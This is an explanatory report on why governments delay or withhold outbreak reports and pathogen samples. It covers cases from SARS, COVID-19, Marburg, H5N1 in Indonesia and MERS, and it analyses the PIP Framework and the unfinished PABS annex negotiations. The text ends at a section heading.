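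Half of them, 28 people, said that lack of staff had a high impact on reporting, more than for any other barrier. Lack of surveillance resources and lack of laboratory resources had 27 each, fear of punishment or blame had 24, fear of media exposure had 23, pressure not to report had 22 and fear of economic damage had 20. The difference between lack of staff and fear of punishment is only four people, so the survey doesn't firmly show that lack of capacity matters more than unwillingness to report.

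Interviewees described how the pressure works. One recalled an outbreak of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that was unusual in the area. The hospital told the province, but the province did not pass the report on because the head of the provincial hospital would have been in trouble. Another had investigated cholera in a town that refused to declare an outbreak for fear of losing tourists. Doctors sometimes got around such obstruction by contacting someone they knew in the national ministry.

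Interviewees said some national governments also wait to notify WHO until they have confirmed an outbreak and started to control it. One interviewee put the delay at a week or two, although the IHR allow 24 hours after a government has assessed the event. Talwar and colleagues suggest that these governments want to be able to say the outbreak is under control, perhaps to avoid trade and travel restrictions. This kind of delay falls between inability and concealment, because the government intends to report the outbreak but chooses when to do so.

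Only 14 of the 27 training programs and networks that the researchers contacted forwarded the survey, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer it. Epidemiologists may also notice an unfilled job more easily than a politician's private instruction. Most respondents in poorer countries thought economic fears had at least some effect, while most of the few in rich countries thought they had none. Only 11 respondents said that punishing people who fail to report would have a high impact, compared with 25 who said this of rewarding those who do.

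People in other regions also withhold information, including those who would be the first to report an outbreak. An article in Think Global Health cites research in which hospital managers in Brazil reportedly suppressed doctors' reports of infections spreading inside their hospitals, and Dutch farmers hesitated to report animal diseases because they feared blame. The IHR bind national governments but do not protect a hospital manager whose career would suffer, and a government may break its obligations because someone several levels below it did not report.

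### SARS, 2002–03

The earliest known SARS patient fell ill on 16 November 2002 in Guangdong, a province in southern China. In early January 2003, doctors in the city of Heyuan told provincial officials about a cluster of severe pneumonia cases that included hospital staff. Provincial experts investigated, while a local newspaper assured readers there was no epidemic.

National officials were probably aware of the problem by late January. In a 2004 account of the epidemic, the political scientist Yanzhong Huang describes a report that provincial and national health ministry experts finished on 27 January. They marked it top secret, and for three days nobody authorized to open it was available. Chinese rules at the time treated an infectious disease outbreak as a state secret until the ministry announced it, so provincial officials could not lawfully have warned the public on their own.

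The rest of the world heard about the disease on 10 February through ProMED, an international email service for outbreak news. WHO's official report followed a day later, when the disease had already infected more than 300 people in China. Tsai and colleagues note that both reports came three months after the outbreak began.

From then on, ignorance in Guangdong cannot explain the national government's statements. On 14 February the ministry told WHO that the outbreak was coming under control. A week later a doctor from Guangdong infected other guests at a Hong Kong hotel, and they carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. On 26 March China raised its figures, reporting that Guangdong had 792 cases and 31 deaths by the end of February. In early April the health minister said Beijing had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, then told journalists that one military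 hospital there had 60. On 20 April the government raised Beijing's confirmed case count from 37 to 339 and removed the minister and the city's mayor.

Part of the undercount in Beijing may have been organizational, because military hospitals did not report to the civilian ministry. But Baker and Fidler (2006), in *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, cite China's early fear that disclosure would harm its economy and foreign trade. The IHR did not yet cover SARS, though they add that states frequently failed to report even the diseases it did list.

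### COVID-19, 2019–20

After SARS, China built an online system through which hospitals could report dangerous infections directly to national authorities. This left much less of a technical excuse for reporting late. But *The New York Times* reported in March 2020 that hospitals in Wuhan deferred to local health officials, who kept cases out of the system. The Associated Press and the Chinese magazine Caixin reported many of the private exchanges described below that same year.

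| Date | Wuhan and Hubei | National government |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2019 | A doctor's report of unusual pneumonia cases reaches the district health authority. A commercial laboratory tells another hospital that a patient has a new coronavirus. | No clear evidence that senior officials know. |
| 30 December | The city's health commission asks hospitals for cases and forbids them to release information without permission. Its notices leak online. | The head of the national disease control center reportedly learns of the cluster from the leaked notices. |
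| 31 December | The commission announces 27 cases and says it has no clear evidence of spread between people. | Experts from Beijing arrive in Wuhan. |
| 1–3 January 2020 | Police announce action against eight people for spreading rumors and reprimand Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues. | Laboratories receive orders not to publish findings without permission. China answers questions from WHO. |
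| 5–16 January | Wuhan announces no new infections. The city and the province hold their annual political meetings. | Government laboratories already have the virus's genome, but release it only after a Shanghai scientist publishes it on 11 January. |
| 14 January | Hubei's officials hear the national assessment, along with those of other provinces. | The head of the National Health Commission tells them privately that this is the most severe challenge since SARS and that spread between people is possible. |
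| 20 January | Wuhan is three days from lockdown. | A government expert tells the public that the virus spreads between people. |

Until 30 December the delay was mainly local. Hospitals and city officials had strong signs of a SARS-like disease, but the national authorities apparently did not. WHO's office in China learned of the outbreak on 31 December from the city's announcement on the internet, not from a notification. WHO asked for information the next day and got a reply on 3 January, after the 24-hour limit set by the IHR.

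During January, responsibility for the delay shifted to national officials. They had experts in Wuhan from December 31, restricted what laboratories could publish, and warned the public six days after privately warning the provinces. Some of the delay came from real uncertainty. Wuhan had few approved tests until mid-January and counted only patients who met narrow criteria, which partly explains why it reported no new infections for days. But a lack of tests does not explain why the government withheld a genome that its own laboratories had already sequenced.

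Local and national officials also blamed each other. On 27 January, Wuhan's mayor said on state television that a local government could disclose such information only with authorization from above. Think Global Health places more of the blame on local officials. It says that in both epidemics they played down the danger, probably to avoid economic harm and the disruption of political meetings, so the central government received inaccurate information. The dates support this for the first weeks of each outbreak, but not for February to April 2003 or mid-January 2020. The two explanations are also connected, because local officials who expect their superiors to punish bad news will report less of it, and their superiors will then know less.

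### Marburg in Tanzania and Uganda

In a more recent case, Tanzania appeared unwilling to report a suspected outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, in January 2025. On 10 January, WHO received credible information about suspected cases in the northwestern region of Kagera, according to Radar Africa's *Tanzania says no evidence of marburg outbreak after suspected deaths* (2025). Three days later, WHO told its member states about the suspected outbreak, according to ReliefWeb's *Tanzania* (2025). WHO counted nine suspected cases, eight of them fatal.

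The health minister, Jenista Mhagama, replied that as of 15 January laboratory tests on all the suspected patients were negative, and promised to keep WHO and other organizations informed. WHO nevertheless called for further tests at international reference laboratories, according to *Tanzania confirms second Marburg outbreak after WHO chief visit* (2025). On 20 January President Samia Suluhu Hassan confirmed one case at a press briefing with WHO's Director-General beside her (Cullinan, *Tanzania Confirms Marburg Outbreak*, 2025).

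The government may have told the truth both times. If the positive sample came from a patient tested after the 15th, the minister's statement was correct when she made it. The president's statement about deaths is harder to defend. She denied that the disease had killed anyone, according to The Star's *Tanzania finally confirms outbreak of Marburg virus disease* (2025), but her health ministry soon listed one confirmed death and eight probable ones.

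Lack of equipment is not a good explanation for the delay. A mobile laboratory in Kagera found the positive case, and a laboratory in Dar es Salaam confirmed it. Tanzania had also dealt with a Marburg outbreak in the same region in 2023. The US CDC, which supports Tanzania's health system, has praised its progress over the past decade, and the CDC's country director said that Tanzanian laboratories can now diagnose Marburg within hours (Said, 2026, *Tanzania can detect Marburg virus within hours, says CDC*). If the government did hold back information, it gained at most ten days from the date WHO first heard of the cases.

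Uganda behaved differently from Tanzania when it found a Marburg case in June 2026. It notified WHO on 30 June, before telling its own public (Robles, 2026, *Uganda reports Marburg outbreak to WHO*). Health workers found the case because they had stepped up surveillance for Ebola (Xinhua, 2026, *WHO says Marburg virus case detected in Uganda*). Uganda also had less to lose by reporting than Tanzania had, because other countries were already restricting Ugandan travelers over Ebola.

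## Why did Indonesia stop sharing bird flu viruses?

In December 2006 Indonesia stopped sending WHO samples of H5N1, a bird flu that had killed most of the Indonesians known to have caught it. It kept reporting human cases through 2007, more than any other country, but withheld the virus itself, which foreign laboratories needed to track H5N1's evolution and make vaccines. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, wanted fairer access to those vaccines before sharing resumed. The dispute lasted more than four years and brought into public debate the idea of viral sovereignty, the claim that a state owns or controls the pathogens found on its territory.

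### How viruses moved before 2007

Flu viruses mutate quickly, so a vaccine made from an old strain may protect poorly against a new one. WHO has therefore run a network of laboratories since 1952 that collects flu viruses from around the world. It was called the Global Influenza Surveillance Network until 2011 and is now the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System (GISRS). According to Hong's *Viral Sovereignty*, suspected H5N1 patients in Indonesia went to one of 100 designated hospitals, which sent samples to a reference laboratory in Jakarta. Specimens then went abroad to more specialized laboratories called WHO Collaborating Centres.

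The People's Health Movement (2018) points out that the centers that received potentially pandemic bird flu viruses were in rich countries. The centers worked out how each virus differed from earlier ones and turned some into candidate vaccine viruses, versions that a factory can safely grow in bulk. Drug companies got these viruses for free. Most vaccine factories were in Australia, Europe, Japan and North America, and the companies sold the vaccine at market prices.

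*Restricting Access to Pathogen Samples and Epidemiological Data* (Rourke, 2020) says the network had no formal contracts for any of this. In 2005, however, WHO issued guidance that its laboratories would not pass viruses outside the network without the supplying country's permission. Indonesia later complained that companies had received its viruses without its permission.

Other governments had withheld viruses before Indonesia did. Japanese scientists reported delays in getting flu samples from South Korea in 2004. China stopped sharing some flu viruses and resumed in late 2006, shortly after WHO's incoming Director-General, Margaret Chan, promised to press China about it. Indonesia was the first to cite an international treaty to justify refusing.

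### From the first cases to the halt

Indonesia began reporting clusters of human H5N1 infections in July 2005. It counted 19 infections that year and 55 in 2006, and the share of patients who died rose from 63% to 80%. In 18% of cases, nobody could establish whether the patient had been near sick or dead poultry. Scientists feared the virus was starting to spread between people, which it would have to do to cause a pandemic.

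Supari already believed that rich countries would take whatever medicine was available. In a 2008 book, she recalls trying to buy the antiviral drug Tamiflu for Indonesian patients in 2005 and finding that countries with no human cases had bought up the supply. Australia and Thailand shared some of theirs. *Haggling over viruses* (Elbe, 2010) relies heavily on this book, whose English edition Supari withdrew because of what she called translation errors.

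In 2006 an Australian journalist told Indonesia's health minister that CSL, an Australian company, was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian virus. Triono Soendoro, who ran Indonesia's national health research institute, told the *Jakarta Post* that CSL had also tried to market the vaccine without the ministry's consent, according to Our World Is Not for Sale, a campaign network. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler 2008) recounts that WHO made matters worse by acknowledging that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared H5N1 viruses without asking the countries that supplied them. When companies offered Indonesia the new vaccines at commercial prices, the government decided it could not afford them for more than 220 million people.

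Withholding samples would work only if the viruses could not leave the country by another route. On 14 February 2007 the ministry barred the hospitals treating bird flu patients from sharing specimens with other institutions without the minister's consent, according to an American diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*. Supari later tried to evict a US Navy medical laboratory that she suspected of sending viruses abroad, and it eventually closed. She also told Indonesian laboratories to stop accepting foreign donations.

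### Four years of talks

In February 2007 Indonesia signed a memorandum with the American company Baxter about making vaccine for the Indonesian market. The memorandum gave Baxter no exclusive rights to the virus, and the company said it had received no samples, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Indonesian Avian Flu Stance Reveals Potential Weakness in Global System* (2007). That same month, by Supari's account, WHO offered her an upgraded laboratory and as much vaccine as Indonesia needed, but she declined because she wanted Indonesia to receive vaccine by right and not as charity.

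WHO's member states reached a compromise in May 2007, after last-minute negotiations. They asked the Director-General to set up a vaccine stockpile, draft standard terms for sharing viruses and commission a report on patents. They also recognized "the sovereign right of States over their biological resources". Indonesia agreed to resume sharing, but by August it had sent only three specimens, according to WATTAgNet's *Indonesia criticised for not sharing H5N1 samples* (2007). WHO said the samples its laboratory in Japan received in May were unusable because they contained only fragments of the virus and no live virus.

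Meetings in Singapore in July and Geneva in November ended without a full agreement, although WHO committed in Geneva to building a system for tracking where each virus went. Supari told *Nature*, in an interview that appears in BioEd Online's *Q&A*, that researchers could have the viruses but a company wanting to make a vaccine from them would have to negotiate with Indonesia. In May 2008 she promised to put H5N1 genetic sequences in a public database immediately. CIDRAP's *Experts welcome Indonesia's vow to share H5N1 data* (2008) reports that scientists were pleased but thought actual viruses would be better. WHO's members did not settle on new rules until May 2011, when they adopted the PIP Framework.

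### The argument over fairness

In *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism*, Indonesian officials argue that a country has sovereignty over its biological materials, that the sharing system should be transparent, and that poor countries should get a fair return from it (Sedyaningsih, Isfandari, Soendoro and colleagues, 2008). Their demands went beyond vaccine, and Indonesian scientists also resented foreign colleagues who took the credit for research on Indonesian viruses. The officials were proud of having forced the issue. By their account, the Geneva meeting ended with an acknowledgment that trust in the network had broken down, which prepared the way for fundamental change (CIDRAP's *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses*).

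Mike Leavitt, then the US health secretary, agreed that poor countries' access to vaccine was a legitimate problem, but he objected to tying that access to the sharing of virus samples: "World health should not be the subject of barter." He thought that if one country attached conditions, others would add their own until companies could no longer make vaccines. Elbe observes that the principle of sharing without conditions also suited the United States, which wanted viruses from everywhere and had companies able to use them.

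Richard Holbrooke, a former American diplomat, and the journalist Laurie Garrett called Indonesia's position "morally reprehensible". Supari damaged her cause by suggesting that the United States was using the samples to develop biological weapons.

The better, practical objection is that withholding samples also hindered efforts to check whether H5N1 was becoming more dangerous. WHO's laboratories used the samples for this as well as to prepare vaccines, and Indonesia's complaint was mainly about the vaccines. If the virus had begun to spread easily between people, Indonesians would probably have been among the first to die. Still, a government has a duty to its own citizens, as Rourke notes, and Indonesia had been sharing viruses without any assurance that its citizens would get vaccines.

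### What the law required

Fidler considered Indonesia's legal position plausible. No treaty governed the laboratory network. The version of the IHR then in force did not cover influenza and did not require states to share samples of the diseases it did cover. A long-standing practice can become binding custom only if states follow it because they believe the law requires them to. There was little sign that states had shared flu viruses for that reason.

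The revised IHR took effect in June 2007, about six months after Indonesia stopped sharing viruses. The United States argued that the new rules obliged every country to share viruses without preconditions, and Chan argued much the same. The rules require a state to give WHO "public health information" about a possible international emergency, and the United States read this to include samples, because WHO can hardly assess a new flu without them. Fidler adds that Indonesia may have had a duty even before June 2007. It had consented to the rules by letting the deadline for rejecting them pass, and a state that has consented to a treaty must not defeat its purpose before it takes effect.

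The text of the IHR better supports the opposite reading. Its list of the information states must report does not include specimens, which appear only in a separate rule about making their transport easier. An earlier draft would have required states to hand over samples if they suspected a deliberate release, but the negotiators left that provision out. Rourke thinks states had no duty to share samples, and points out that they would hardly have needed to negotiate the PIP Framework if the IHR had already settled the question.

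Indonesia relied on the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 conservation treaty. The convention lets each government decide who may use the genetic resources on its territory. A user needs the country's "prior informed consent" and must agree on terms with it, which usually include a share of any benefits. The treaty defines genetic resources as any material "of plant, animal, microbial or other origin containing functional units of heredity" that has actual or potential value.

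Fidler doubts that the convention should cover bird flu. Governments wrote it to stop foreign companies from profiting from plants and other resources that local people had protected and cultivated, whereas H5N1 had spread into Indonesia, which was trying to get rid of it. Rourke agrees that the convention suits viruses badly, because negotiating each transfer separately is too slow in an emergency, but she has no doubt that viruses are genetic resources. Fidler's argument is a good reason to amend the convention or make an exception to it, but a weaker reason to think that Indonesia misread it.

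The legal debate had limited practical effect because Indonesia had the viruses and no court or agency was going to take them. Fidler concluded that anyone who needed them would have to bargain.

### Why Indonesia, and why then?

Indonesia's explanation, that the exchange was unfair, is the simplest. It accounts well for the country's demands and the sympathy they attracted, but not for why Indonesia stopped sharing when it did while others continued. According to CIDRAP's *Indonesia claims wide support for virus-sharing stance* (2008), Supari said that representatives of 112 countries in the Non-Aligned Movement had backed her at a meeting in May 2008. But the exchange had been equally unfair for decades, and it was also unfair to dozens of other countries that went on sharing. Elbe found no other country that had formally refused, even among Indonesia's supporters.

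Supari's rejection of WHO's offer in February 2007 also suggests that she wanted more than vaccine, though she may have had good reason to distrust the offer. A promise of vaccine is hard to enforce in a pandemic, when the governments of countries with vaccine factories face frightened voters at home. A legal right to vaccine might be more reliable than a voluntary offer, if anyone could make it binding.

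Elbe links the timing of Indonesia's decision to a change in 2005 and 2006, when Western governments came to treat H5N1 as a threat to national security. A British emergency-planning office called it as serious as terrorism, and Barack Obama, then a senator, co-wrote an article warning that a pandemic could destabilize Southeast Asia. Governments rushed to stockpile drugs and vaccines. This showed poor countries that they would get them last, and it made Indonesia's viruses more valuable to the governments stockpiling them. When tests confirmed that the Indonesian strain was distinct and more virulent, Supari wrote that she was happy because it meant "bargaining power!"

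Elbe found no new refusals to share viruses during the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, even though it also caused alarm. This is consistent with his explanation, because H1N1 spread around the world within weeks and every country soon had its own samples. A virus is useful in bargaining only when others fear it and cannot get it elsewhere, and the precautions Supari took against leaks suggest that she understood this. But fear of H5N1 cannot be the whole explanation, because Vietnam also had a dangerous strain and many human cases and did not formally withdraw.

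In *Avian influenza, 'viral sovereignty', and the politics of health security in Indonesia*, the political scientist Shahar Hameiri (2014) argues that Supari used the language of sovereignty as a tool in a domestic political struggle. In his account, control over public health in Indonesia had become fragmented, and some of it had passed to bodies outside the state. The ministry's letter to hospitals fits this well, since it gave her personal control over specimens that doctors and foreign laboratories had been exchanging. Interviews from 2008 that Elbe cites also fit. Some Indonesian officials said she was distracting attention from other failures, and others mentioned that standing up to the West was popular.

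The policy outlasted Supari's term, which ended in 2009, and Indonesian politicians were still defending it in 2010. This suggests that it served more than her ambitions. Domestic politics therefore explains how Indonesia fought the dispute better than it explains why the dispute arose. Hameiri himself counts the foreign alarm over H5N1 among the causes.

Many countries shared Indonesia's grievance about the unfair exchange, but few had the leverage that the fear of a pandemic gave it. Domestic politics probably explains why its minister was willing to use that leverage and refuse an early settlement. None of these three factors would have been enough alone, which may be why formal refusals have been rare.

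### What the PIP Framework exchanges

The 2011 framework covers flu viruses with the potential to cause a human pandemic, such as H5N1, but not seasonal flu. It replaced the informal practice with two standard contracts. The first governs transfers between GISRS laboratories, which agree not to seek patents on the viruses themselves. The second is between WHO and any outsider that receives a virus, such as a drug company or university.

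A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs that signs the second contract must choose at least two commitments from a list. One option in WHO's *SMTA 2*, the model text, is to donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine in "real time", so that WHO gets its share as the factory produces it rather than after richer customers have theirs. A company can also reserve vaccine for WHO at an affordable price, or license its technology. Universities can sign without giving anything, but 29 of 76 academic and research institutions offered something, mostly training, according to WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts*. A public online system tracks each virus, which addresses one of Indonesia's complaints.

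Companies that use the network also pay WHO a total of $28 million a year. WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution* says that each company's share depends on its nature and capacity. Most of the money is for preparing for a pandemic, and some is for responding to one. Preparation includes strengthening laboratories in countries where they are weak.

By 2026 these payments had reached $350 million and supported 86 countries, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. WHO had also signed more than 100 of the second type of contract, which give it a claim on about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antiviral drugs and 250,000 diagnostic kits.

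So far the framework has delivered money, training and equipment. Its promise of vaccine is untested because there has been no flu pandemic since 2009 and COVID-19 was outside its scope. The promised 11 percent may also be too small. A 2009 consultancy report that Elbe cites estimated that manufacturers could make 2.5 billion doses in the first year of an H5N1 pandemic. WHO's share would be 275 million doses for all the countries that depended on it, which is less than the current population of Indonesia alone.

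The contracts bind companies but not the governments of the countries where their factories are. In 2009 Australia told CSL, the company at the center of Indonesia's complaint, to meet Australian needs before exporting H1N1 vaccine to the United States. A government that did the same in the next pandemic could delay WHO's doses even if the manufacturer wanted to keep its promise.

### Did the settlement make withholding easier?

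Rourke thinks the framework solved a narrow problem but created a wider one. By recognizing states' sovereign right over their biological resources, WHO's members accepted the principle behind Indonesia's refusal. They then made special terms for one group of viruses, which implied that every other pathogen remained under national control. In her view, governments learn from this to withhold a pathogen during an emergency, when it is most valuable. She believes WHO missed its one chance, in 2007, to argue for exempting all pathogens in a global health emergency.

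The PIP Framework did not even guarantee access to the viruses it covers. In 2018 *The New York Times* reported that China had withheld samples of H7N9, another bird flu, from the United States for more than a year. One American source told the newspaper that countries don't own their viruses any more than they own the birds in their skies. Rourke replies that the Convention on Biological Diversity gives countries authority over both. China faced no direct legal penalty because the framework's sharing rules are not binding on states.

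Her legal point is stronger than her claim about incentives. Her own history shows that states were withholding viruses before 2011, and the convention already gave them a justification. Brazil shared few Zika samples in 2016 because of a new national law that put the convention into effect, not because of the PIP Framework. Without the framework, more countries might also have withheld flu viruses, though no one can observe that alternative.

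Rourke favors an agreement that covers more pathogens and gives the countries that supply them something in return. States are now negotiating one, the PABS annex, and hope to finish it by May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)).

### The MERS samples

Soon after states adopted the PIP Framework, Saudi Arabia had a similar dispute over a virus the framework did not cover. In 2012 Mohammed Ali Zaki, an Egyptian microbiologist at a hospital in Jeddah, could not identify the cause of a patient's pneumonia. He sent a specimen to Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, apparently without the Saudi health ministry's consent. The laboratory found a new coronavirus, later named Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) coronavirus. Zaki announced the discovery through ProMED, the email service that had carried the first international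 news of SARS. Days later he and the Dutch researchers applied for a patent on the virus's genetic sequence.

The Saudi government said that the patent violated its sovereign authority and hindered research. Chan sided with the government, telling WHO's members in 2013 that no patent would stand in the way of public health. Many scientists were angry with her because they thought Saudi Arabia had been slow to report cases and there were reports that it had refused to share samples.

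The Saudis had grounds to object to the patent, but requiring their consent to share samples would also have given them control over news of the outbreak. The rest of the world learned of MERS because a doctor sent a sample abroad without asking permission. If every specimen needs a ministry's permission to leave the country, a foreign laboratory is less likely to reveal an outbreak that the ministry would rather keep quiet.

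## Why can states still not agree on sharing pathogens?

Since COVID-19, countries have again been negotiating what a country should get for handing over a dangerous virus, a question Indonesia raised in 2006. WHO's members agreed on the outline of an answer in the Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025, but they have not finished the annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing (PABS) that is meant to settle the details. Most developing countries want companies to sign binding contracts before receiving a pathogen or its genetic sequence. The European Union and other rich countries with large drug industries want samples and data to move quickly and with fewer conditions.

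### What Article 12 promises

Under Article 12 of the agreement (World and Japan Database, 2025), countries would quickly share "materials and sequence information" on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Materials are physical samples, and sequence information is the pathogen's genetic code, which a laboratory can email and which may be enough to start designing a vaccine. The contracts under the PIP Framework for pandemic flu did not cover sequences.

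In return, participating manufacturers would sign contracts with WHO. In a pandemic emergency, each would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of the vaccines, drugs and tests it makes against that pathogen, as it makes them. It would donate at least half of this, or 10% of its production, and WHO could buy the rest at affordable prices. For a public health emergency of international concern, the more common and less severe alert, Article 12 calls only for "options" on access and sets no percentage. The article also provides for annual payments, training and licenses for manufacturers in developing countries.

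Under Article 12, the doses would go where the health risk and need are greatest. That makes medical sense, but a country that reported a new virus within a day would have no better claim to them than one that hid its cases. In Africa's meningitis vaccine program, by contrast, a government had to report cases to get vaccine. Article 12 could therefore make the exchange fairer between rich and poor countries without giving any one government much more reason to report first.

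Both sides can find support in Article 12. It puts sharing pathogens and sharing benefits "on an equal footing", as developing countries often point out. It also calls for both traceability and open access to data, although data that anyone can download anonymously are hard to trace.

No country can sign the agreement yet, because the resolution adopting it requires WHO's members to adopt the annex first. At least 60 countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect, according to *Negotiating Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS)*. This order protects developing countries from a treaty that takes effect without the benefits they wanted. It also lets a dispute over the annex hold up the rest of the agreement.

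### The missed deadline

Negotiators started work in July 2025 and had until the May 2026 World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's members, to finish. In March the officials chairing the talks circulated a compromise draft. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan (2026) attacked it in *Bureau PABS Text Only Accommodates EU’s Unreasonable Demands, Promoting Biopiracy*, written for Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports the developing countries' position. Many delegations insisted on working from an earlier text instead. On 1 May the negotiators agreed that they needed more time (WHO, 2026). The Assembly gave them up to another year.

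The extension included one gain for developing countries. In Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty*, Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute notes that the extension instructs negotiators "to develop legally binding contracts" but doesn't specify what the contracts should contain. She thinks the negotiators have made more progress than the draft suggests, because diplomats now understand how laboratories and databases work and have begun to offer compromises.

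In July, African governments proposed a "federated" model and the European Union a "hybrid" one, as Cullinan (2026) reported in *Pandemic Talks Consider Two Opposing Models for Pathogen Sharing*. Talks in September narrowed some differences over definitions but settled nothing. When negotiators met on 2 November, WHO's Director-General urged them to accept a system that works and improve it later. They ended the session without an annex, and WHO reported a renewed commitment to finish by May 2027. WHO will elect its next Director-General that month, and Patnaik (2026), in *Global Health Negotiations Proceed in the Backdrop of Elections at the WHO*, expects the campaign to affect the talks.

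### Which pathogens, and how early?

Negotiators have roughly agreed that the definition of covered pathogens should combine a list of known ones with criteria for new ones. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes a remaining dispute over wording. Most developed countries want the definition to cover pathogens "including" those two groups, which would allow it to cover others too. Many developing countries want to know exactly what they would have to share, so they prefer "comprised of", which would limit the definition to those two groups.

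Pathogens that cause serious outbreaks but not pandemics are a harder problem. The 2026 Ebola outbreak was one of these, so the 20% target would not have applied even if Article 12 had been in force. According to Ramakrishnan, some developed countries want access to such pathogens without promising products in return. One developing-country delegate told him that, as long as this continues, "we will not be able to take obligations to share". The European Union has accepted in principle that some benefits should be shared in these smaller emergencies too, but the details are unsettled.

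States also disagree about when a country must report a pathogen. Many countries, most of them developed, propose that a country notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. The European Union reportedly wants to prevent governments from withholding such a finding because the pathogen poses no immediate danger. Other governments want to assess the risk before notifying anyone, since researchers may find a new virus in a remote animal population when it has infected no people.

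States are understandably cautious, because reporting an outbreak can harm them. But a risk assessment without a deadline would repeat a weakness of the IHR's 24-hour rule. Negotiators have not even agreed that sharing should be a legal duty.

### Contracts before access

The Africa Group and the Group for Equity, an alliance of developing countries from several regions, together represent more than 80 countries and about three-quarters of the world's people. Viviana Munoz Tellez and Nirmalya Syam of the South Centre, a policy organization of developing countries, describe the standard contracts that the two groups proposed in December 2025. Their basic rule is "no contract, no transfer". A company would have to accept these terms before it received a sample or sequence:

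- It would pay up to 1.5% of its gross revenue from each product or service based on the shared material into a common fund.
- It would reserve 20% of production for WHO in a public health emergency of international concern as well as in a pandemic, at not-for-profit prices in the lesser emergency.
- It would claim no patents on the material or on anything developed from it.
- It would license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries without charging royalties.

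Under these demands, the maker of a vaccine with $10 billion in annual sales could owe $150 million a year, more than five times what all companies together pay under the PIP Framework. The patent ban would be even harder for companies to accept, because it would cover their own inventions. The South Centre suggests a compromise in which companies keep their patents but give WHO licenses that it can pass on.

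The two groups want to settle the terms before an emergency because they remember COVID-19. *Pandemic Talks*, an opinion article in Health Policy Watch, estimates that late and unequal access to vaccines may have caused more than a million deaths. The European Union's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, has criticized the demand for contracts as a "transactional approach". Indonesia, which now speaks for the Group for Equity, answered in September that there was "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to" (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

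The European Union accepts contracts, but not as a condition in every case. Slides titled *PABS Hybrid Model* (2026) present three options for a country that supplies a sample. Under the green option, the recipient accepts safety and transfer terms but owes no benefits. Under orange, it promises to sign a benefit-sharing contract, and under red, it must sign one before receiving the sample. Countries could also share pathogens outside the system on whatever terms they liked.

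The case for this flexibility is that companies can refuse to join. A demanding contract would produce no vaccines if no large manufacturer signed it, and according to the slides, the hybrid should not be compared with an ideal system that might not attract those companies. Rich countries also want to protect their drug industries' ability to develop new products, according to the *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026). In its 2022 Berlin Declaration, the industry offered to reserve part of its production for poorer countries in a pandemic. But it has long opposed making access to pathogens depend on such commitments, because negotiations over access could delay its research.

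The freedom to choose may be worth less to suppliers than it appears, because if a virus is circulating in three countries and one of them chooses green, a company can get samples there and ignore the conditions set by the other two. Sangeeta Shashikant of Third World Network also raised a legal objection, telling Cullinan (2026), in *Pandemic Talks*, that sharing without benefit conditions violates the "equal footing" that Article 12 requires. The South Centre adds that the March draft would have bound states to share even if no manufacturer had joined. It wants a minimum number of manufacturers to sign before countries' duties begin, which fits Article 12's requirement that all parts of the system start at the same time.

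### Should databases register their users?

Scientists already share sequences on different terms. Anyone can download data from GenBank, a public American database, without registering. GISAID, which many laboratories used for COVID-19, requires users to identify themselves and accept its conditions. Pathoplexus, a newer platform, lets scientists choose whether to restrict the use of the sequences they submit. In 2026, researchers in Switzerland used it to release a hantavirus sequence without restrictions, while Ugandan and Congolese researchers published their Ebola sequences there but limited how others could use them.

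Most negotiators accept that each sample and sequence should carry a permanent identifying tag, but they disagree about what the tag is for. It can link a vaccine to a particular virus if the company keeps it attached, but it cannot show who downloaded the data. The South Centre therefore wants every user to register, because otherwise nobody could tell who owes benefits. It points to GISAID as evidence that registration is practical.

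Scientists who oppose tight controls fear delays. *Pathogen Sharing* (Fletcher, 2023) reports that the first COVID-19 vaccines went into production 66 days after a Chinese scientist put the virus's sequence online. Requiring users to register seems unlikely, on its own, to have delayed the vaccines much, since GISAID requires registration and was widely used during the pandemic. Limits on passing data to others could do more harm, because researchers often combine sequences with patient records, protein structures and wastewater data from many sources.

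The Africa Group's federated model has the strictest controls. Countries or regional centers would keep the samples and data, and users would register with a central catalogue that directs each request to whoever holds the material. Users could analyze data where they are stored but take away only the results. To answer fears of delay, the proposal cites a European genomics project that works across 22 countries and answers queries in 5 to 30 minutes.

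That project was built for human genomes, which need protection for privacy reasons. A vaccine developer may also need more than a quick reply to a query, such as the full sequence and the freedom to work on it with partners. Unlike a contract, however, custody lets a poor country stop a user's access without suing a foreign company.

### Who would run and pay for the system?

Negotiators broadly agree on having an expert advisory group, but not on its powers or whom it should report to. The Africa Group wants the countries that join the agreement to set the rules collectively, rather than leave them to WHO. Who makes these decisions also affects the other disputes, because someone will have to update the list of pathogens and decide whether a new virus meets the criteria.

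States also disagree about how much companies should pay. Some want payments only to cover the cost of running the system, while others want them to rise with sales of products made from the shared material, as under the 1.5% proposal.

### Does withholding a virus give leverage?

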